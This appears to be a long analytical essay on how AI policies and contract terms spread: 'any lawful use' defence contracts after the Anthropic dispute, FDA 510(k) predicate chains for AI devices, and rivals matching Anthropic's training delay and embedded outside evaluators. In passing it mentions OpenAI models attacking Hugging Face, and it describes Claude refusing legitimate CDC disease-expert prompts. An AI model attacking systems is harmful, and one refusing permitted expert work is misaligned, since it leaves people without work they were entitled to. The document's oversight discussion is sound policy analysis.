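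None of this requires anyone to care about equal treatment. But once most suppliers have signed, officials can present the remaining company's terms as a demand for special privilege. Hegseth did this when he told Anthropic that the other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

### OpenAI asks for the same terms for everyone

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement to put its models on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The first two cover the same uses as Anthropic's exceptions, and OpenAI wrote that several other leading labs generally shared all three.

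The contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract locks in those laws and policies as they stand now, so relaxing them later would not change what the contract allows. OpenAI also runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety systems and has its own security-cleared engineers involved. On 2 March the two sides added that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys.

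OpenAI's terms as written are weaker than a flat ban on autonomous weapons, but they may be easier to enforce. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own restrictions and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. This parity claim is unusual because OpenAI made it on behalf of its rivals. Sam Altman said the dispute was dangerous for Anthropic, competition and the country, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He also had more self-interested reasons. He acknowledged that a future legal dispute could expose OpenAI to the same designation, and common terms would make it harder for a rival to win contracts by offering fewer safeguards.

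Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, wrote that those terms, which OpenAI and xAI had accepted, were the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected" (Engadget, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the offer included some of Anthropic's own proposed language on surveillance and autonomy (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

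In May the department announced deals with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. The department said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. With xAI, OpenAI and Google, that made seven suppliers. Anthropic was not among them, and Michael said it remained a supply chain risk, DW reported.

A term that one company had fought over in February had become standard by May. The best explanation is pressure from a powerful customer and competition for its contracts. Hegseth had ordered the wording in January, and every supplier had since seen how refusing could hurt a company. The shared phrase doesn't prove that all seven have equal terms, since OpenAI's contract attaches further conditions to it.

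### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about them. On 27 August, the federal court in California set aside the designation made under a military procurement law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, so only its distrust of Anthropic distinguished the company from its rivals. The judge wrote that the department could choose any supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties for criticism.

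On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 supply chain law that defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the department could reasonably fear losing functions it needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

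Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling lets the department impose the same terms on every supplier without any of them demanding equal treatment.

The ruling allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear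 the case.

### Chatbots for a dollar

Civilian agencies had adopted rival chatbots with much less conflict. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced on 6 August 2025 that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each for a year. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price six days later and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google followed on 21 August at 47 cents per agency, and xAI on 25 September at 42 cents for 18 months.

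At those prices, the companies were plainly competing for future customers. None of them had to complain of unequal treatment, because GSA wanted rival products and had added the first three to its list of approved suppliers on the same day. Their offers are a clear case of competitive matching, which GSA encouraged.

Federal guidance encourages agencies to build on each other's work. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to share the AI code and models they develop, with some exceptions, and asked the General Services Administration to set up a shared collection of resources for buying AI. Cloud services can also go through a security review in a federal programme called FedRAMP. Under a 2022 law, when a service passes, other agencies presume that the review is adequate for their own approval, though they can still require more. Claude passed at the programme's highest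 level in June 2025.

Agencies dropped Claude even faster than they had adopted it. On 27 February 2026, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. Their records show that they were obeying Trump's order rather than copying one another, as the dates alone might suggest. State Department staff gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president.

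### A military term in civilian contracts

The Defense Department's wording soon appeared in civilian purchasing. In March, GSA published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have applied across its AI contracts. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), the clause required contractors to license their AI systems to the government for "any lawful" purpose and to ensure the systems would not refuse requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

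The clause would also have applied these terms to companies that never dealt with the government. Another law firm, Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every provision, even though it used that provider's model under a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

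The similar wording doesn't show that GSA copied the Defense Department. Both answer to the same president, who had just attacked Anthropic for trying to make the military obey its terms of service, so they may have been following the same policy.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version of the clause in June. It limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA issued the clause for use at the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause included changes industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

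The results likely differed partly because GSA asked for public comments, which let suppliers object to the same text together. Hegseth negotiated with each AI company separately, so he could tell the company that refused that the others had not.

### How to tell an equality slope from other kinds of spread

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of policies from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and responded to pressure from state governments. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect. Larger cities learned more from others' experience and were less affected by imitation, competition and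 state pressure.

Learning and imitation can look identical from outside, but a government that learns is interested in how a policy worked, while one that imitates is interested in who adopted it. An equality slope differs from all four because it depends on people who object to unequal treatment. The table applies these distinctions to an office that adopts an AI tool after another office has.

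| Why the tool spreads | What moves the later office | Evidence that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | how well the tool worked elsewhere | it studied the results and passed over tools that failed |
| Competition | what it would lose by waiting | it matches only offices that compete for the same people or money |
| Imitation | the earlier adopter's size or reputation | it adopts before any results exist |
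| Pressure from above | an order, a law or a condition on funding | it acts soon after the order and stops when the order lapses |
| Equality slope | a complaint that only some have the tool | people who opposed the tool support extending it once others have it |

The last row requires records of how people's positions changed. Suppose a legislature's ethics committee opposes chatbots for everyone, but the upper house gets one anyway. Committee members might then vote to give the lower house the same tool. This is an equality slope if they do so because the lower house's staff deserve equal treatment, whereas if they do so because the upper house's trial went well, they have learned from the trial.

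### Governments that named a peer as their reason

When governments do name a peer, they usually do so for reasons other than fairness. In August 2025 Britain's Home Office announced ten vans with live facial recognition for seven police forces. It pointed to the Metropolitan Police in London, which had made 580 arrests with the technology in 12 months. The Home Office was appealing to results, although the number of arrests doesn't show how many the police would have made without the technology.

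A state can also cite a peer when it adopts a restriction. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. She said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Her reason was consistency between states, which also makes compliance easier for companies. She didn't argue that it was unfair for California's rules to apply while New York had none.

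Courts routinely cite each other. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It cited a 2010 decision in which Indiana's supreme court had accepted a similar tool at sentencing. Wisconsin's court also adopted Indiana's limit that such scores should not determine the length of a sentence. Adopting a peer's limits along with its permission is easier when the peer has published its reasoning.

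In all three cases, the later adopter gave a reason that would still apply even if nobody objected to unequal treatment. OpenAI's request on behalf of its rivals is closer to a fairness claim than any of these reasons.

### What a peer's approval is worth

Following another agency is often sensible, because an office with a small budget can't test every product and a peer's trial provides evidence of whether a tool works. Uniform terms also protect suppliers from favouritism. The California court found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which is harder when every company has the same published contract. Since companies have only weak legal rights to equal treatment, a common contract may protect them better than a lawsuit.

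Many agencies can adopt a chatbot after very little testing. Suppose one agency tries a chatbot on 200 memos and finds no serious errors. It can be about 95% confident that the serious error rate on similar memos is below 1.5%. If nine more agencies adopt the chatbot because of that test, an eleventh agency sees ten users but only one test. If all ten had tested 200 memos each for serious errors and found none, the upper limit would be 0.15%. For an office that handles 100,000 such memos a year, the limit would fall from 1,500 serious errors to 150.

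Neither figure would help an office that wanted the chatbot to assess benefit claims. An approval covers a particular task, set of data and amount of human checking, and a change in any of them can make the earlier test irrelevant. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court required warnings that COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing" and that no completed study had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. FedRAMP approval has a similar limit, because its reviewers check a service's security and a secure chatbot can still give wrong answers.

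The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of this problem in 2025. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because its safeguards were suitable for the general public but not for disease experts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Uniform contracts can also hide differences between products, such as when one company's model is reliable enough for a task and another's is not. Amodei told the Defense Department that Anthropic's limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The department could answer that it tests models itself before it uses them. A good compromise would be for agencies to share test results freely but each repeat the tests that depend on its own task and data.

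### School districts that refused to follow

Government bodies can also decline to follow their peers. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Miami-Dade, one of the largest American school districts, was giving Google's chatbot to more than 100,000 high-school students. In September 2026 the two largest districts restricted student use instead, as Education Week reported in "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

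Both districts had their own experience to draw on. New York had blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. Los Angeles had introduced a chatbot called Ed in March 2024 and shelved it within months, after the company that built it ran out of money. Their refusal also fits Shipan and Volden's finding that the largest cities are the least inclined to imitate, though two districts are too few to confirm it.

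The bans also suggest why an equality slope may be weak in schools. A moratorium for all students gives none of them grounds to complain of unequal treatment by the district, so Los Angeles can satisfy people who want "all or none". New York treats older and younger students differently, but schools routinely draw lines by age, and few parents are likely to find this one unfair. Both districts can also reverse their decisions fairly easily, as New York did in 2023. But wealthier families can still pay for a chatbot at home, and parents who can't afford one may come to see the ban itself as unequal.

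## AI medical devices cleared because they resemble earlier ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to let a company sell a medical device because it resembles one already on sale. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get permission by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States have come to market this way.

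Congress created the route in 1976, when it began to require full safety reviews for the riskiest new devices but let older ones stay on sale. As the Supreme Court explained in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), Congress let equivalent new devices skip the full review so that makers of the older devices would not have a monopoly and improvements could reach the market quickly. The law therefore accepts the parity claim in advance, and an applicant who shows equivalence doesn't have to argue that unequal treatment would be unfair.

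### How the test works

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval, which requires extensive clinical evidence. The 510(k) route is mainly for Class II, which includes most AI devices.

The applicant names an earlier device, called the predicate, and FDA reviewers check whether the new device has the same intended use. The claim fails if it doesn't. Otherwise, reviewers compare the technology, and a device with the same technological characteristics as the predicate passes. If the technology differs, the claim fails when the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Otherwise, the applicant must show with data that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

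Suppose one company sells a program that marks possible lung nodules on scans for a radiologist to check, and a rival builds one with a newer kind of neural network. Despite the different technology, the questions are still how many nodules the program misses and how many false alarms it raises. If the rival's program instead sent patients home without a radiologist seeing the scan, nobody would catch its mistakes, which would raise a different question and probably make it a different use.

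The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications, which are the particular diseases and patients it is for. A device with a new indication can therefore still have the "same intended use" as an earlier one. This lets reviewers treat two devices as alike despite obvious differences, which Volokh warned can also happen with distinguishable cases.

Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 21 through premarket approval, and 40 through De Novo, the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, but the 510(k) share has been steady. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a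 study that found 1,376 of 1,430 devices, also 96.2%, had come through 510(k) by the end of 2025.

### Chains of predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later one, so clearances form chains. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices originated, in the first generation, from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

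The share of predicates without AI had barely changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied 168 devices from that year and identified the main predicate for 155 of them. Those 155 devices cited 141 different predicates, of which 91 used AI and 50 (35%) did not. The sample was incomplete, since the FDA later listed 253 AI devices for 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

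A predicate without AI is not necessarily a problem. If an older program and a neural network measure the same part of the heart, testers can compare both with an expert's measurements. A predicate that performs a different task is more worrying, because its results are weaker evidence of how well the new device should perform.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to estimate how common such changes are in 1,227 FDA summaries. About 30% mentioned a change in intended use, target condition or patients compared with the main predicate, and 16% mentioned a new body part or a much wider range of body parts. These figures are rough, since the model's answers about changes of use matched those of human readers only 70% of the time.

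They also describe only one link in a chain. If each link independently has a 16% chance of changing the body part, the chance of at least one change in five links is 58%. In 2024, the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so a chain growing at that pace would add five links in about 11 years.

### From breast lesions to heart disease

*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced 98 radiology devices cleared by October 2023 back through the earlier devices they resembled to the first in each chain. One chain went from breast lesions to heart disease in two steps.

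| Device | Year of application | Task | What it shares with its predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | 2017 | assessing breast lesions | no predicate (De Novo) |
| Koios DS for Breast | 2019 | assessing breast lesions on ultrasound | the organ and the disease |
| EchoGo Pro | 2020 | detecting coronary artery disease on ultrasound | the type of scan |

Each device has something in common with the one before, but QuantX and EchoGo Pro examine different organs for different diseases. When the FDA authorised QuantX, it defined the new type of device broadly enough to include several types of scan and any lesion suspicious for cancer. Koios fits that definition easily, but EchoGo Pro stretches it because coronary artery disease isn't cancer.

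*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that applicants have to provide performance data that support their own device's indication, so EchoGo Pro would still have needed testing on hearts. But the comparison with Koios gave reviewers little help in judging whether EchoGo Pro's results were good enough, because accuracy at finding breast lesions is a poor yardstick for accuracy at finding diseased arteries. Devices with only a general indication, such as improving images, usually get clearance without data on specific clinical tasks.

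Another chain began in 2018 with OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures. Transpara, a breast cancer program, was cleared with OsteoDetect as a predicate and then became the most common predicate for later breast cancer programs. Only four of OsteoDetect's descendants look for fractures.

Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatches among the other 73 devices. Of these, 67 do triage, flagging urgent scans so that a doctor looks at them sooner. The first triage device looked for strokes, but fewer than half of the 67 examine the brain, so the researchers apparently counted triage as the same function whatever the organ. How far a chain has drifted depends partly on how broadly one describes the task, and FDA reviewers must also choose how broadly to describe it when they decide whether two devices have the same use.

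### Recalls and missing tests

Recalls of AI devices are uncommon but often come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

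*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. But recall rates also differed greatly by type of product, at 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. In a model that adjusts for such differences, a typical hardware device with no reported safety problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it lacks a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance if it has one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges overlap almost completely.

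Rigorous clinical testing of these devices is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Not every device needs such a study, and a program that only sharpens images might reasonably need less. Still, for most devices, doctors don't know whether using them helps patients.

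None of this shows that clearing devices by similarity causes harm. To show that, researchers would need comparable devices that took another route, and only 61 of the 1,614 on the FDA's list did. Those 61 are newer in kind or riskier, and at the 4.8% recall rate Ren and colleagues found overall, we would expect only about three recalls among them. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall a device over a fault that hurt nobody, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy may never appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

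Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether drift is dangerous. Devices with a changed intended use got their first adverse event report at 0.83 times the rate of others, and devices for a new body part at 1.43 times. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results did not rule out a tripled rate for new body parts. Errors in the model's reading could also have obscured a real effect.

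Problems with the predicate were a much stronger warning sign. The new device's rate was about nine times as high if the predicate had earlier adverse event reports, and 6.5 times as high if the predicate had been recalled. Devices may inherit faults from their predicates, but widely used products and their successors may also generate more reports. Li and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. If devices do inherit faults, the law does little to prevent it, because a device can still serve as a predicate after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it. In 2023 the FDA proposed recommending, but not requiring, that applicants avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

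A slow decline in quality would be hard to detect. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a median sample size of 300 among studies that reported one. Suppose 100 of the 300 patients have the disease and a new device detects 90 of them. The margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the study can't reliably distinguish this device from a predicate that detects 94%. If every device were two points worse than its predicate, none would look clearly worse, but after five generations the detection rate would have fallen from 94% to 84%. Manufacturers could equally be improving their devices with each generation. None of these studies measured accuracy along a chain of devices, so they don't show which is happening.

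### The case for the route

The main benefit of the 510(k) route is speed. In 2024 the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo, though some of that gap is because unfamiliar devices take longer to assess under any rules. The route is also cheaper. In fiscal 2025, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) application and $162,235 for De Novo, before the cost of any extra studies.

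Lower costs matter most to small companies. According to AuntMinnie, 502 of the 740 companies with an AI device on the FDA's list had only one. If each of these 502 companies had to run a large trial that its established rival never ran, the rival would gain the kind of protection Congress wanted to prevent in 1976. Hospitals and patients would lose too, because a second program for spotting strokes may cost less or work with scanners that the first doesn't support.

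Device makers also make a fairness argument about AI as a whole. *AI Myths vs. Facts* (2024), from the industry's trade association AdvaMed, emphasises that AI devices follow the same routes and receive the same oversight as all other devices. That is true, but it doesn't show that the rules suit software whose errors are hard to predict from its design.

Lee and colleagues sensibly suggest that clearances should expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. New companies could still enter the market quickly, but a mistaken clearance would be easier to undo and less likely to become the basis for a long series of later ones.

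### What limits the drift

Later companies take on the obligations of the earlier device, called the predicate, along with its permission. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the new device's classification, its special controls (requirements for that type of device, such as particular tests or warnings), and the evidence of safety and effectiveness the applicant needs for the comparison.

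If a device has no suitable predicate, or its technology raises questions that the predicate's did not, the manufacturer can ask for De Novo review. The FDA then assesses the device on its own merits and can write special controls for the new type. But the device can then serve as a predicate, so one De Novo decision may lead to many later clearances. The QuantX chain shows that the number depends heavily on how broadly the FDA defines the type.

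A predetermined change control plan limits how a single product can change. In it, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. If another company uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its own device with the version from before those updates, so the baseline doesn't move with each update. Only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had such a plan. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, so they may have become more common since.

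### Devices built on large language models

As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The manufacturer of the first one will probably struggle to find a predicate, because a program that writes free-text reports can invent a symptom or recommend an unrequested treatment, and a program that outlines nodules can't. If the first such device goes through De Novo, competitors will be able to cite it as a predicate, so a broad definition of the device type could allow clearance of devices for very different medical tasks.

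In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper to gather views on assessing the risk of generative AI devices, reviewing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance, so it changes no rules. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Reviewers would then give more weight to what a device can do and less to its resemblance to earlier devices.

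The paper also discusses files that the developer of an underlying model could submit to the FDA to support other companies' applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. That requirement would block the parity claim that a model must be acceptable for a new task because the FDA has already accepted it for another.

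In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that by early October the FDA had put AI guidance among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

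### A written test and an official to apply it

AI companies have no comparable process for releasing models. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, no rule specified which similarities mattered, whether to count safeguards, or what the government should do if Anthropic was right. Under OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, the company chooses the rival, makes the comparison and acts on its own conclusion, whereas a device maker has to name its predicate, submit evidence and wait for a decision from an official who gains nothing from its sales. Youssef and colleagues could trace the chains of predicates because the FDA publishes summaries that name them, but outsiders can't trace the comparisons in an AI company's internal safety reports.

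The 510(k) test would be hard to copy for AI models because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model can be used to repair a hospital's software or to attack it. A regulator could instead base the test on a dangerous capability, and give a new model the same terms as an earlier one only if it was no more capable in that area and had safeguards at least as strong. The regulator could also compare each new model with the first in its chain, to avoid the drift that took medical devices from breast lesions to heart disease in two steps.

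## Anthropic's delay of November 2026 and whether rivals match restraint

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next generation of models. He hoped that competitors would slow down too, and asked Congress to make them. If competitors do slow down, that will be evidence that restraint can spread from one company to another, as permission sometimes does.

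### What Anthropic announced

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several separate measures, which some news reports confused. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model. The six weeks apply instead to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a model that Anthropic has not yet built. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the measures correctly.

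| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | the start of training for the next generation of models | at least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | general release of new frontier models | until Anthropic's misuse filters improve |
| Limited internal use | employees' full use of one frontier model | while Anthropic tested it further and strengthened controls |
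| Waiting period | use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The release pause had begun earlier and has no end date.

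Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose half its lead. The loss could be smaller, since researchers can keep preparing for a training run that hasn't started. It could be larger, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved.

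The 14-day wait probably sets a company back much less. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a company that keeps using the old model for 14 days loses only about 2.3 days of progress. If the new model doubled the speed, the company would lose seven days. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models are best at improving their successors, which is the situation that worries Amodei. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that he wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

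Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Rumours about an encryption breakthrough at the company were circulating, so the delay may not explain the rise. But investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, which might make other companies less afraid of slowing down.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei has long defended Anthropic's place at the frontier with his theory of a "Race to the Top". In this theory, a company shows that some responsible practice is possible, and competitors adopt it because recruits, customers and journalists come to expect it. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

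This is a case of competitors matching each other's caution. Amodei describes the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check how often it has worked.

The theory should work better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Two companies might compete for the same 100 researchers and normally get 50 each. If one lets in outside evaluators and ten researchers switch to it for that reason, the other should do the same when ten researchers are worth more to it than the evaluators cost. A six-week delay costs far more, so the same ten researchers might not be worth it. Recruits also have to notice the practice, and a rival may be able to win them back with a programme that only sounds similar.

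### The spread of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed them for every frontier company in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the essay's two further steps. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards that limit the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

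Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It promised evaluators a permanent place in the company, the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control. It already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

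Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then urged similar steps across the industry. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The timing of Altman's pledge is good evidence that he was matching Anthropic's. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and Altman could have promised embedded evaluators at any point in the following weeks, but he did so on the same day as Amodei and promised the same kind of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

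But both companies were under the same pressure. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter about being able to slow AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Three days before the first essay, news broke that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Hugging Face attack also gave companies a reason to let evaluators in earlier, whatever their rivals did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

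The most plausible account combines the two. The shared pressure made both companies willing to accept evaluators, and Anthropic's announcement determined when Altman made his promise. The government may have had more influence on what OpenAI did next. When OpenAI announced its programme, it said it was keeping its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI also adopted the name of the practice but offered a more limited version of it. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, whereas Anthropic promised permanent access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed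 to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo negotiated the right to explain these limits publicly. Recruits and journalists can therefore compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, which may put pressure on OpenAI to improve its own.

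A better test of Amodei's theory would be a company that let evaluators in after losing recruits to Anthropic, without first having had an embarrassing incident or made a promise to the White House.

### Does Anthropic also pull rivals forward?

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build both safer and more powerful models, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade for the world because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

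Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. He also thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If others will build it anyway, he argues, a careful company can lower the total risk by showing them how to do it more safely.

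CA23 (2026), a critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

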